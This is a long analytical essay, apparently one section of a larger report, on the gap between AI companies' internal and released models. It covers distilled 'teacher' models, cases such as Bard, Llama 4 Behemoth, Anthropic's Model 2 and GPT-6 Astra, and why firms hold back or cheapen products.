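One of Gwern's examples was Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic never released. In 2024, Anthropic sold two successive versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller, mid-sized model. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Scaling Laws*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic had finished training Opus and that it performed well. Instead of selling Opus, they said, Anthropic used it to write training data for Sonnet and to grade Sonnet's answers. Understanding AI quoted this passage in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*.

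Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contradicted this in January 2025, writing that the company had not trained Sonnet in "any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls* reproduces the statement.

Amodei's denial may not cover the version of Sonnet that Gwern was writing about. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* reports that Amodei dated Sonnet's training to nine to twelve months earlier. That fits the version released in June 2024. According to *Anthropic CEO*, a post on Hugging Face, Gwern was writing about the improved version from October, informally called 3.6. Amodei's sentence also leaves open whether Anthropic had trained a 3.5 Opus and used it for something else. Still, Amodei was in a position to know how Anthropic had trained Sonnet, so his denial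 should count for more than the rumour, and Claude 3.5 Opus is at best a possible example of a hidden teacher.

### Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 4

Two other cases are better documented. When Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, many early users found it weaker than ChatGPT. In February, Pichai's (2023) *An important next step on our AI journey* had announced that Bard would start with a "much smaller" version of LaMDA, a language model Google had unveiled two years before. This version needed much less computing power, so Google could offer it to more people. Popular Science's *Google's own upcoming AI chatbot draws from the power of its search* reported the same reason. When Bard opened in March, Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback* still described the model as lightweight and promised more capable ones later.

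Google also had the full-sized LaMDA and PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model it had described in a research paper in April 2022. Google didn't say whether it had made the small LaMDA by distillation, but either way Bard ran on a cut-down model from an older family, so it was poor evidence of the best Google could do. It was even worse evidence that AI progress had slowed, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a week before Bard opened. Bard did correctly suggest that Google's products were behind OpenAI's.

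Meta's Llama 4 looked like a similar case at first. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced Scout and Maverick, which each use 17 billion parameters per token. It also previewed their teacher, Behemoth, which used 288 billion per token and had nearly two trillion in total. Meta distilled Maverick from Behemoth while Behemoth was still training, so most of Behemoth's computation served both models. According to Meta, Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. When Scout and Maverick disappointed people, a defender of Meta could have replied that a much stronger model was coming.

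In May 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed its Behemoth model from April to June and then to autumn or later. According to Reuters' summary, *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (Babu, 2025), engineers were struggling to improve the model, and some staff doubted that it was enough of an advance to release. Senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for the lack of progress, according to another account of the same article, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025).

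In July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests (summarised in Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*). By August, Meta's AI team had abandoned Behemoth and was building a new model from scratch, according to another Times report (summarised in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again*, 2025). The newspapers relied on unnamed sources, but their accounts are consistent with each other and with Behemoth never coming out.

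Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) give a technical explanation in *Meta Superintelligence*, which is partly their own inference. Behemoth divided long texts into fixed blocks, and the first token of each block had little access to the preceding text, making long chains of reasoning difficult. Meta also changed its source of web data partway through training and had trouble cleaning the new data. Distillation let Scout and Maverick avoid some of Behemoth's design flaws, but they were still "bound by the limitations of their source". Meta's benchmark claims may still have been accurate. Meta called Behemoth state of the art among non-reasoning models, but by April 2025 reasoning models were setting the records in mathematics.

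So Bard was a misleading guide to its developer's best model, and Llama 4 was a fairly good one. An observer could have partly predicted this. Google had published detailed results for PaLM ten months before it announced Bard, and its reason for using a small model was cost. Behemoth, by contrast, was unfinished, and only Meta had tested it. A company may hold back a model because it costs too much to serve or because it isn't good enough to sell, and each new delay made the second explanation more likely for Behemoth. Even then, the failure was Meta's rather than the whole field's, since OpenAI put o3 on sale in the same month that Llama 4 came out.

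### What a student reveals about its teacher

If a small distilled model can solve a problem, its much larger teacher probably can too. The student's performance is then a lower bound on the teacher's, though the teacher is often much better. In the experiments by Bao and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter teacher answered about 87% of the mathematics questions correctly, while its smallest student answered 38% correctly.

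The bound fails when the student is larger than the teacher. Every time Bao and colleagues trained a large student on a smaller teacher, the student outperformed it. The largest student answered 77.7% of the questions correctly after training on the smallest teacher, which answered at most about 41% correctly. The student had already learned a lot in its earlier training, and distillation mainly improved its use of that knowledge. A student could also overtake its teacher in a particular skill if the developer gave it extra training afterwards. The lower bound is therefore safest for a pair like Behemoth and Maverick, where the teacher is many times larger, and for skills that the student learned mainly from the teacher.

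A large gain from distillation doesn't prove that the teacher was strong. Meta credited distillation from Behemoth with substantial improvements in Maverick, but Behemoth itself disappointed. Lu and Liu got a slight improvement from a teacher that was less than half the student's size and had trained on less text.

Students inherit some of their teachers' strengths. In a formula that Bao and colleagues fitted to their results, the student's error rate is nearly proportional to the teacher's. If one of two same-sized teachers makes half as many mathematical errors as the other, its student should also make about half as many as the other's student. A distilled product that is unusually good at mathematics therefore probably had a teacher that was good at it too. But the formula treats every teacher larger than the student as if it were the student's size, so it can't be used to estimate how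 much better a much larger teacher is than a small product.

A student's weaknesses are weaker evidence about its teacher, because a small model may fail at things its teacher does easily. It plausibly loses obscure facts first, since it has fewer parameters to store them in, but none of these studies tested obscure facts separately. Lu and Liu's results suggest that a student stays closer to its teacher on unfamiliar material than on the kind of text both trained on. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. When their student learned from the largest and longest-trained teacher, its perplexity was about 72% higher than the teacher's on the familiar kind of text and about 44% higher on 11 other collections, including computer code, legal documents and medical questions.

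Distillation also improved the student's predictions more on those other collections (by up to 8.9%) than on familiar text (4.3%). This counts against the idea that distilled models lose robustness first, at least in this mild sense of robustness. But predicting unfamiliar text is much easier than handling trick questions or finishing a long task without help, and a distilled product might still fall further behind its teacher on those harder tasks.

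## How far internal models run ahead of released ones

For weeks or months at a time, an AI company may have a model, such as an unreleased teacher, that is better than anything its customers can use. The internal-public gap is the distance between the internal frontier and the released frontier, and it limits what anyone can learn from even the most careful test of a public model. Outsiders can usually measure the gap only after the company has released the model or admitted to having had it. The table lists four cases in which they can date both ends of the gap at least roughly.

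| Model | Existed inside the company by | Public release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of pretraining) | March 2023 | about 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023 (as the project "Q*") | September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (in use by staff) | June 2026 (as its successor, Fable 5) | about 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | mid-August 2026 (OpenAI was delaying its release) | early September 2026 | at least 3 weeks |

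The clocks start at different stages of development, so small differences between these lags mean little.

### GPT-4 and o1

The first two lags come from Buck and Anders's essay *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI still had to train GPT-4 to follow instructions and test it, so it had a finished product for less than the full seven months before release. In the middle of that period, in November 2022, it launched ChatGPT on the older GPT-3.5. Many people therefore formed their first impression of modern AI that winter from a model that OpenAI had already surpassed. GPT-4, released in March 2023, avoided some of the mistakes that a critic using ChatGPT in December might have listed as limits of AI.

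The o1 lag is less certain. Buck and Anders count from November 2023, when Q* already existed, but Q* may have been an early experiment much weaker than the o1 that OpenAI later released. The secrecy probably mattered more than the exact lag, because o1 came from a new method, training a model to reason at length. Since o1's release, the frontier has risen on the Epoch Capabilities Index more than twice as fast as non-reasoning models had. Someone extrapolating from public models in the summer of 2024 would therefore have underestimated both the current level of capability and the coming rate of progress.

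### Competition and prompt releases

Buck and Anders argue that lags like these have become rare. Because of competition, companies now tend to release models soon after they finish training and evaluating them, so employees learn about new capabilities only slightly before outsiders do. OpenAI's large lead in 2022 allowed it to wait, but a company that waits seven months today would probably launch a model that rivals had already beaten.

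The essay is best known for an estimate of 2.5 months, which measures how useful inside information would be to Buck, not how far internal models are ahead of public ones. A job at a frontier company would be about as informative as seeing now everything he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. Much of the inside information concerns how companies train models to behave safely and how they handle problems, and Buck and Anders consider model capabilities secondary. Buck already talks to company researchers all the time and hears rumours, so a member of the public would gain more from inside access.

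Buck and Anders both write from outside the AI companies, which gives them a slight motive to conclude that outsiders miss little. However, Buck asked company staff for their own estimates, and the median was similar. Both also expect the trend to reverse if one company pulls far enough ahead, for instance because its AI speeds up its research. That company would be under less pressure to release anything.

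They wrote after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview but said it would not release it. They point out that Anthropic still published the model's test results about a month after staff began using it. Outsiders knew roughly what the model could do long before they could try it. The public can therefore learn about a company's most advanced internal models before getting access to them, but only as much as the company chooses to disclose.

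### Anthropic's Model 2

The best-documented internal lead is small. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering events up to 15 July, disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model the company offered. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it was one of the exploratory versions the company routinely trains without intending to sell.

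The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, in *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), soon published exact scores of 158.91 for Mythos Preview, 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 162.79 for Model 2, which it credited to an X user. The scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic calculates from internal benchmark results. Model 2's lead of 1.5 points over Mythos 5 matches two other accounts of the report, *Anthropic Risk Report* by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* by Lü (2026) for the business outlet Yicai. Lü adds that the data were limited and the margin of error wide.

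Anthropic's next publication, the *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, dated 1 September, gives Mythos 5 a score of 159.46, which is 1.8 points lower than the press figure. The press figures may still have been right, because Anthropic recalculates every score whenever it adds models to the index. Only differences between scores from the same calculation are therefore informative. Even those are uncertain, since the 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 156.3 to 165.5, about six times as wide as Model 2's lead. Some of this error probably affects both models alike, which would make the difference between them more reliable than either score.

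At 14 points a year, a lead of 1.5 points equals about 1.3 months of progress. This conversion applies Epoch AI's trend to Anthropic's scale, which Anthropic says is not directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview a day after publication to distinguish the two indexes. A rough check using only Anthropic's scale gives a similar rate. In the press figures, Anthropic's best score rose by 2.4 points between Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in June, or about 14 points a year. Two noisy scores can't establish a rate, but they give no reason to think the conversion is badly wrong.

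Model 2 probably didn't stay ahead for long. In the September calculation, Mythos 5.1 scores 2.5 points above Mythos 5, a larger lead over Mythos 5 than Model 2 had in August. Anthropic confirmed that Mythos 5.1 and Model 2 are different models. If both leads are about right, Anthropic released a model that was better than Model 2 by this measure less than three weeks after revealing that Model 2 existed.

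Model 2 was much further ahead on Anthropic's own research problems. The company tests models on CoBench, a set of 449 technical problems that its engineers solved. A model receives the code, logs and internal messages as they stood at the time and has to find the cause. Another model then grades its diagnosis. Lü reports scores of 62.8% for Model 2, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

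Mowshowitz suspects that the AECI understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic didn't bother to give an internal research tool a full range of general skills. Mowshowitz presumes that Model 2 was several releases ahead for internal purposes. The CoBench scores lend this some support, but the test is an odd measure, since Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor on it. Mowshowitz also relies on Anthropic's statement that Model 2 was a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but this only sets an upper limit on the jump.

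Anthropic had reasons both to present Model 2 as impressive and to play it down. It was about to sell shares to the public, and Lü interprets the report as a signal to investors that the company was still at the frontier. But under its safety policy, Anthropic plans to have extra protections in place by the time AI has doubled the pace of the company's research, which it maintains hasn't happened. Mowshowitz (2026) disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and reports that the evaluator METR later estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times inside Anthropic, and possibly up to 3. Because Anthropic had both motives, a modest figure with wide error bars is more believable than a dramatic one would have been.

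Outsiders occasionally get to test a model before its release. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days, and its findings appear in the September system card. The model generally did better than public models on METR's tasks. Its lead was largest in a contest to train a small language model quickly, although METR thought Anthropic might have trained Mythos 5.1 on similar tasks. The model was still below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. The gap therefore varies too much between tasks for a single number to describe it well, and it seems widest where a computer can score the result.

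### OpenAI's use of Astra before release

OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra at least three weeks before paying users did. By 14 August 2026, Axios was reporting that OpenAI had slowed the model's release because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September, releasing it first to selected organisations and over the following days to paying users. The lag was probably longer than three weeks, because staff must have had the model for some time before they could assess it. OpenAI describes this period in the internal deployment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

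Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described what AI was doing inside the company. OpenAI had aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It considered that goal met. Researchers were writing code faster, running more experiments and giving agents harder tasks. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a model. OpenAI cautioned that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much as these measures did.

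By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, Fortune (2026) reports. The Rundown AI's *Inside OpenAI's agent-powered research boom* reports that the top tenth used more than $7,000 a day and that about 80% of researchers ran four or more agents at once. At 20 working days a month, $600 a day comes to about $12,000, while ChatGPT's most expensive personal plan costs $200 a month. Insiders would therefore get more out of AI than customers do even if both had the same model, and some of what looks like a secret model from outside may be ordinary models run on a very large budget.

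These figures don't show how much of the work Astra did. Tibo Sottiaux of OpenAI has stressed the company's internal use of Astra before its release, but a researcher's daily spending could also have gone on GPT-5.6 or other models. As The Rundown AI observes, OpenAI's account makes it more plausible that early access helps a lab build its next model, but doesn't measure how large that advantage is. OpenAI has an interest in describing its research as fast, since it has told investors and recruits to expect an automated researcher by March 2028. In the same post, however, it conceded that it does not yet know how to automate AI research fully and safely.

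### Evidence for a wider gap

In late November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) reported a much larger gap. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to sell. Recent advances had shocked the companies' own researchers. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

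Many of the two dozen sources presumably saw the same few models and heard the same arguments, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the view is common inside the companies than that it is correct. People who want a slowdown also have a reason to emphasise how powerful the models are. The phrase "far more powerful" is vague, and an employee might use it for a lead of three points on a capability index if those points allowed the model to finish work that its predecessor couldn't.

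Neither company dismissed the story, which makes their replies informative. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and mentioned that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model for security reasons. Both answers make the companies look good, and Anthropic's shareholders may welcome the suggestion that its best model is still to come. But exaggerating would also be risky, since both companies face regulators who might act on what they say.

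Mathematical results are evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. A month earlier, OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI's experimental olympiad model had likewise shown its mathematical ability in July 2025, before customers could use it.

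A proof is excellent evidence of what the internal frontier can do, because nobody can produce a correct one by exaggerating. It is weaker evidence of a gap between internal and released models. Showing a gap would require giving the best released model the same problem, with the same computing power and help from a mathematician, and seeing it fail. Nobody has published such a comparison for the Riemann hypothesis. The single prompts are some evidence against the idea that OpenAI's success came only from elaborate human guidance, though a model can do an enormous amount of computation after one prompt. A research version may also be specialised. If it is much better than Fable 5.2 at number theory but no better at anything else, the general gap could be small.

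Together, the proofs and the Axios report make it likely that the gap in late November was wider than Model 2's lead in July, at least in mathematics. They don't show how much wider, and the last public numerical estimate was four months old by then.

### Whether the gap will grow

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between AI companies' best internal models and the ones they sell to grow. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help a company build the next one. The company has to write filters against misuse, prepare secure servers with its cloud partners, deal with lawyers and the press, and train the model for tasks such as designing slides. A model used only for AI research inside the company needs none of this. As models start to replace workers, each release may also provoke the public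 or the government, while using the same model privately would attract less attention.

Patel thinks the benefits of releasing models will shrink at the same time. A company that believes AI will soon improve itself (recursive self-improvement) would expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's model a little sooner. In the interview study by Field, Douglas and Krueger, half of 20 researchers also expected companies to use models capable of advanced AI research only internally, though they didn't necessarily accept every step of Patel's argument.

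Patel is campaigning for a rule that would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. A growing gap between internal and released models makes that rule more attractive, so the essay concentrates on why the gap would grow and gives less space to what a company gives up by delaying release. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. After about that long, a company that stopped releasing its improvements would be charging for products that customers could replace with free ones. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, to over $11.5 billion, according to Lü, and investors had valued the company on the assumption that this growth would continue.

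A company can therefore sustain a very long lag only if it can pay for its chips without competitive products, either because investors will fund it on the promise of superintelligence or because all its rivals hold back too. Either is possible, but until one happens, the lag of open-weight models roughly limits how far companies can let their products fall behind their internal models.

### Months and capability points

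The same gap can look stable in months and grow in capability. If progress is steady, the two are related by

gap in points = months of lag × points gained per month

so a company that always releases its models after the same delay will hide twice as much capability when progress is twice as fast. The table shows this for three lags. The middle row uses the recent trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the others use half and double that rate.

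| Rate of progress | 1-month lag | 2.5-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points a year | 0.6 points | 1.5 points | 4.1 points |
| 14 points a year | 1.2 points | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
| 28 points a year | 2.3 points | 5.8 points | 16.3 points |

The lag between internal and released models has shortened since 2022, but the capability gap hasn't shrunk in proportion, because models now improve faster. When they improved at half the present rate, a seven-month lag amounted to a gap of about 4 points. A lag of three and a half months now produces the same gap.

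The formula fails when progress comes in jumps. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic's staff had used the model for only about a month before the company published its results. During that month, outsiders were about a month behind on the calendar but perhaps seven months behind in cybersecurity capability. An estimate in months is therefore ambiguous, because it can mean either how long insiders have had a model or how long the public trend would take to catch up with it.

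Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview raised the company's trend line once without permanently speeding up progress, because its later models have stayed above the old line by a similar margin. If that is right, the gap between internal and released models widened suddenly in the spring and narrowed again when the public got access in June.

All of these figures are small compared with the gap between ordinary products and the best released models. Even at full effort, the model behind free ChatGPT is about 18 points below the best models already on sale. A hidden lead like Model 2's would add 1.5 points to that gap, and a seven-month lag at the current rate of progress would add about 8.

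### Held back for cost or for safety

A company's reason for holding back a model affects which abilities the public misses. If the model is too expensive to serve, customers get one that is weaker at nearly every hard task, though those who pay more can often get closer to the frontier. If the company fears misuse, the missing abilities may be confined to a few fields, and paying more may not unlock them.

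Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are a clear example of the second case. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as the same underlying model, and the 5.1 versions also share the same parameters. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. In Fable 5.1, a quick check of the model's internal activity flags requests that may involve cyberattacks, and a second model helps decide whether to block them. On most interfaces, blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

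On cybersecurity tests, Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic didn't report separate results for it. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a complete working exploit in 245 of 250 trials against a version of the Firefox browser, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. Someone who judged the model by Fable's performance on such a task would badly underestimate it, even if they paid for more effort. They could still judge its essay writing or ordinary programming quite accurately. Some harmless requests also trigger the filters, so Fable's performance suffers a little outside the dangerous topics too.

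OpenAI delayed an entire model, Astra, for safety reasons. In *Path to Astra*, published two days before the launch, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This claim deserves more trust than one with no consequences for the company, because it obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards and every week of delay cost sales. It is still flattering, though, and a company could use it to make a late product look powerful.

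Model 2 does not fit neatly into either category. Anthropic described it as exploratory, and Mowshowitz suggests that it may have been specialised for internal work, too dangerous to sell or too useful to competitors. Weak demand could also explain why it was not released. Lü cites figures from the payments company Ramp showing that Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4% of business customers' spending on Anthropic's models, which suggests that most customers were content with a cheaper model. If customers rarely pay for the best model on sale, a slightly better one may not be worth releasing.

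A company's stated plans are also a poor guide to how long a model will stay unreleased. Anthropic said in April that it did not intend to release Mythos Preview to the public, but by June it was selling Fable 5, with the most dangerous abilities blocked. Xinzhiyuan pointed to this case when Anthropic made a similar statement about Model 2.

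## Whether choosing a cheap product is itself a sign of slowing progress

Choosing to sell a cheap model can itself be a sign of slowing progress. Cheap products often disappoint even while AI is improving quickly, so cost-cutting can explain a weak launch without any slowdown. But a company may choose the cheap model because its expensive one was barely better, and few customers will pay ten times as much for an improvement they hardly notice. In that case the slowdown led to the cost-cutting, and the weak launch is still evidence of the slowdown.

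### Two reasons to build cheaply

A company may need to keep costs down for reasons unrelated to its research. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, most of them on the free plan, and chips are scarce, so OpenAI would need a model that is cheap to run, no matter how good its best one was. If a product is cheap for these reasons, its weakness is poor evidence about frontier capability.

The pressure to sell a cheap product may instead come from poor returns to scale. A company might train a much larger model, find it only slightly better, and sell a smaller one because it can't charge enough to cover the cost of running the larger one. The choice of a cheap product would then itself be a sign of slowing progress. Economists would call this choice endogenous because it depends on the rate of progress they are trying to measure.

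The earlier worked example took the cheap product as given and asked only how surprising its weakness was, which moved a 20% belief in a stall to 27%. If the choice of a cheap product depends on progress, the choice is evidence too. Suppose a company launches a cheap product with a probability of 0.8 if progress has stalled and 0.5 if it is on trend. Then

P(cheap and weak | stalled) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

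P(cheap and weak | on trend) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

The likelihood ratio of 2.4 raises the belief from 20% to 37.5%. The table covers all four possible launches, using the same probabilities as before for a full-strength flagship.

| Launch | Probability if stalled | Probability if on trend | Likelihood ratio | Belief in a stall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and weak | 0.72 | 0.30 | 2.4 | 37.5% |
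| Cheap and strong | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 9% |
| Full-strength and weak | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 31% |
| Full-strength and strong | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1% |

With these numbers, a weak cheap product leaves a higher probability of a stall than a weak flagship does, which reverses the earlier result. A company that releases an expensive flagship believes it has something worth paying for, so the release lowers the probability of a stall to 9% before anyone tries the model. A disappointing result then raises it to 31%.

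The objection is weaker when everyone already knew the product would be cheap. An observer who learns only that a launch is cheap should raise their probability that progress has stalled from 20% to 29%, and the weak reception accounts for the rest of the increase. But a free chatbot for hundreds of millions of people has to be cheap whether or not progress has stalled, so the observer learns nothing from its low cost and the estimate stays at 27%. For example, Google built Bard on a small model in early 2023, when the frontier was rising fast. The objection is strongest when a company tries an expensive model and then retreats to a cheaper one, as OpenAI did in 2025.

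### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet". The model did not reason before answering, and its improvements came from scaling up ordinary training. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025). The table shows OpenAI's own scores for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model released four weeks earlier.

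| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test and answered far more factual questions correctly than either GPT-4o or o3-mini. But o3-mini did much better than GPT-4.5 in science, mathematics and fixing software, at a thirty-fourth of the price per output token. The price difference per answer was smaller because o3-mini is a reasoning model and generates many more tokens for each answer.

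OpenAI had modest expectations for GPT-4.5. According to Geek News Central (2025), a launch document that leaked early described it as "not a frontier model" and placed it below o1 and o3-mini on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* cites a score of 45% on a coding benchmark where Anthropic's cheaper Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60% without extended thinking. Willison also waited 112 seconds for the model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Quartz reported that Sam Altman called the model "giant" and "expensive" and said OpenAI couldn't offer it to Plus subscribers immediately because the company was out of GPUs.

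In April, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and told developers that they would lose access to GPT-4.5 on 14 July, less than five months after its release. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 performed as well or better in important areas at a much lower cost, and that OpenAI wanted to prioritise future models, according to Techzine. Epoch AI's capability scores from late 2025 support the comparison, at 137.4 for GPT-4.1 and 137.2 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists GPT-4.1's input price as $2, a thirty-seventh of GPT-4.5's. Some customers disagreed, and one wrote in the developer forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* that GPT-4.5 was "far far better" and that they would pay more for it. ChatGPT's most expensive plan kept the model, but Altman said in August that other subscribers couldn't have it because "it costs a lot of GPUs" (quoted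 in Willison (2025)).

What happened with GPT-4.5 is close to what the objection describes. OpenAI built a much larger model, charged up to thirty times as much for it, and went back to cheaper ones within months. Anyone who had given the objection little weight should then have given it more.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. OpenAI probably trained it with less computing power than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Scaling may have failed, or it may still have worked but produced smaller gains per dollar than training models to reason.

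Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues for the second. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, the later stages that teach a model to give good answers. Epoch's illustrative figures for a model like GPT-4.5 are $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. New reasoning methods then made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining, and it would cost another $4 million rather than another $400 million. At those prices, a company should put its next dollar into post-training even if pretraining works as well as it always did.

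Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training allowed a developer to cut pretraining tenfold without losing performance, which would reduce the cost from $202 million to $22 million. This estimate is rough, based on limited data, and varies between benchmarks. It also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the company had not cut back its search for better models.

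OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch thinks this would have taken too many experiments and too much time, when Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding and people had expected a "GPT-5" since late 2023. Chips were also a constraint. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably about half, for three months.

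Serving costs may explain less of GPT-5's small size than one would expect. Epoch AI mentions them as a possible further reason for keeping the model small, but points out that OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a cheap one. The need for a cheap product therefore doesn't fully explain why OpenAI didn't train a bigger model first.

Both explanations predict a small GPT-5, so its size doesn't favor either one. One way to distinguish them is to check whether GPT-4.5 performed worse than its size predicted. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, then extrapolated from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 performed on or above the trend. This is only weak evidence against a failure of scaling. GPT-4.5 should have beaten a trend based on compute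 alone, because OpenAI had two more years of improved training methods by then.

Other very large models of 2025 support the pessimists' view. Meta never released Behemoth. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, but it was not markedly better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Poor training methods could explain both cases, but three large and disappointing models in one year are a fair reason to doubt that greater size was bringing worthwhile gains.

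The explanations differ most over what should happen next. If scaling had failed, companies would have had no reason to return to it. If they favored reasoning training only because it improved models more per dollar, that advantage had to end as spending on it grew. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending would rise from $2 million to $200 million in eight months, and tripling it would then cost as much as tripling pretraining. In September 2025, Epoch therefore forecast that OpenAI's next flagship would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

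In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. It was the first model the company had pretrained from scratch since GPT-4.5, and it set new highs in coding, computer use and office work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. This time, the new pretraining run was a success. The model's size is less clear. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told reporters that it needed fewer tokens than GPT-5.4, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), and it responded as fast as GPT-5.4, which would be surprising for a vastly larger model on the same hardware.

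Prices are also some evidence against the objection that expensive models are no longer worth their price, because in 2026 companies have been selling models that cost several times as much as GPT-5. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens, the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40. Anthropic set the price of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at $50, less than half what it had charged for Mythos Preview. A high price doesn't prove that a model is large, since companies can also raise prices because chips are scarce.

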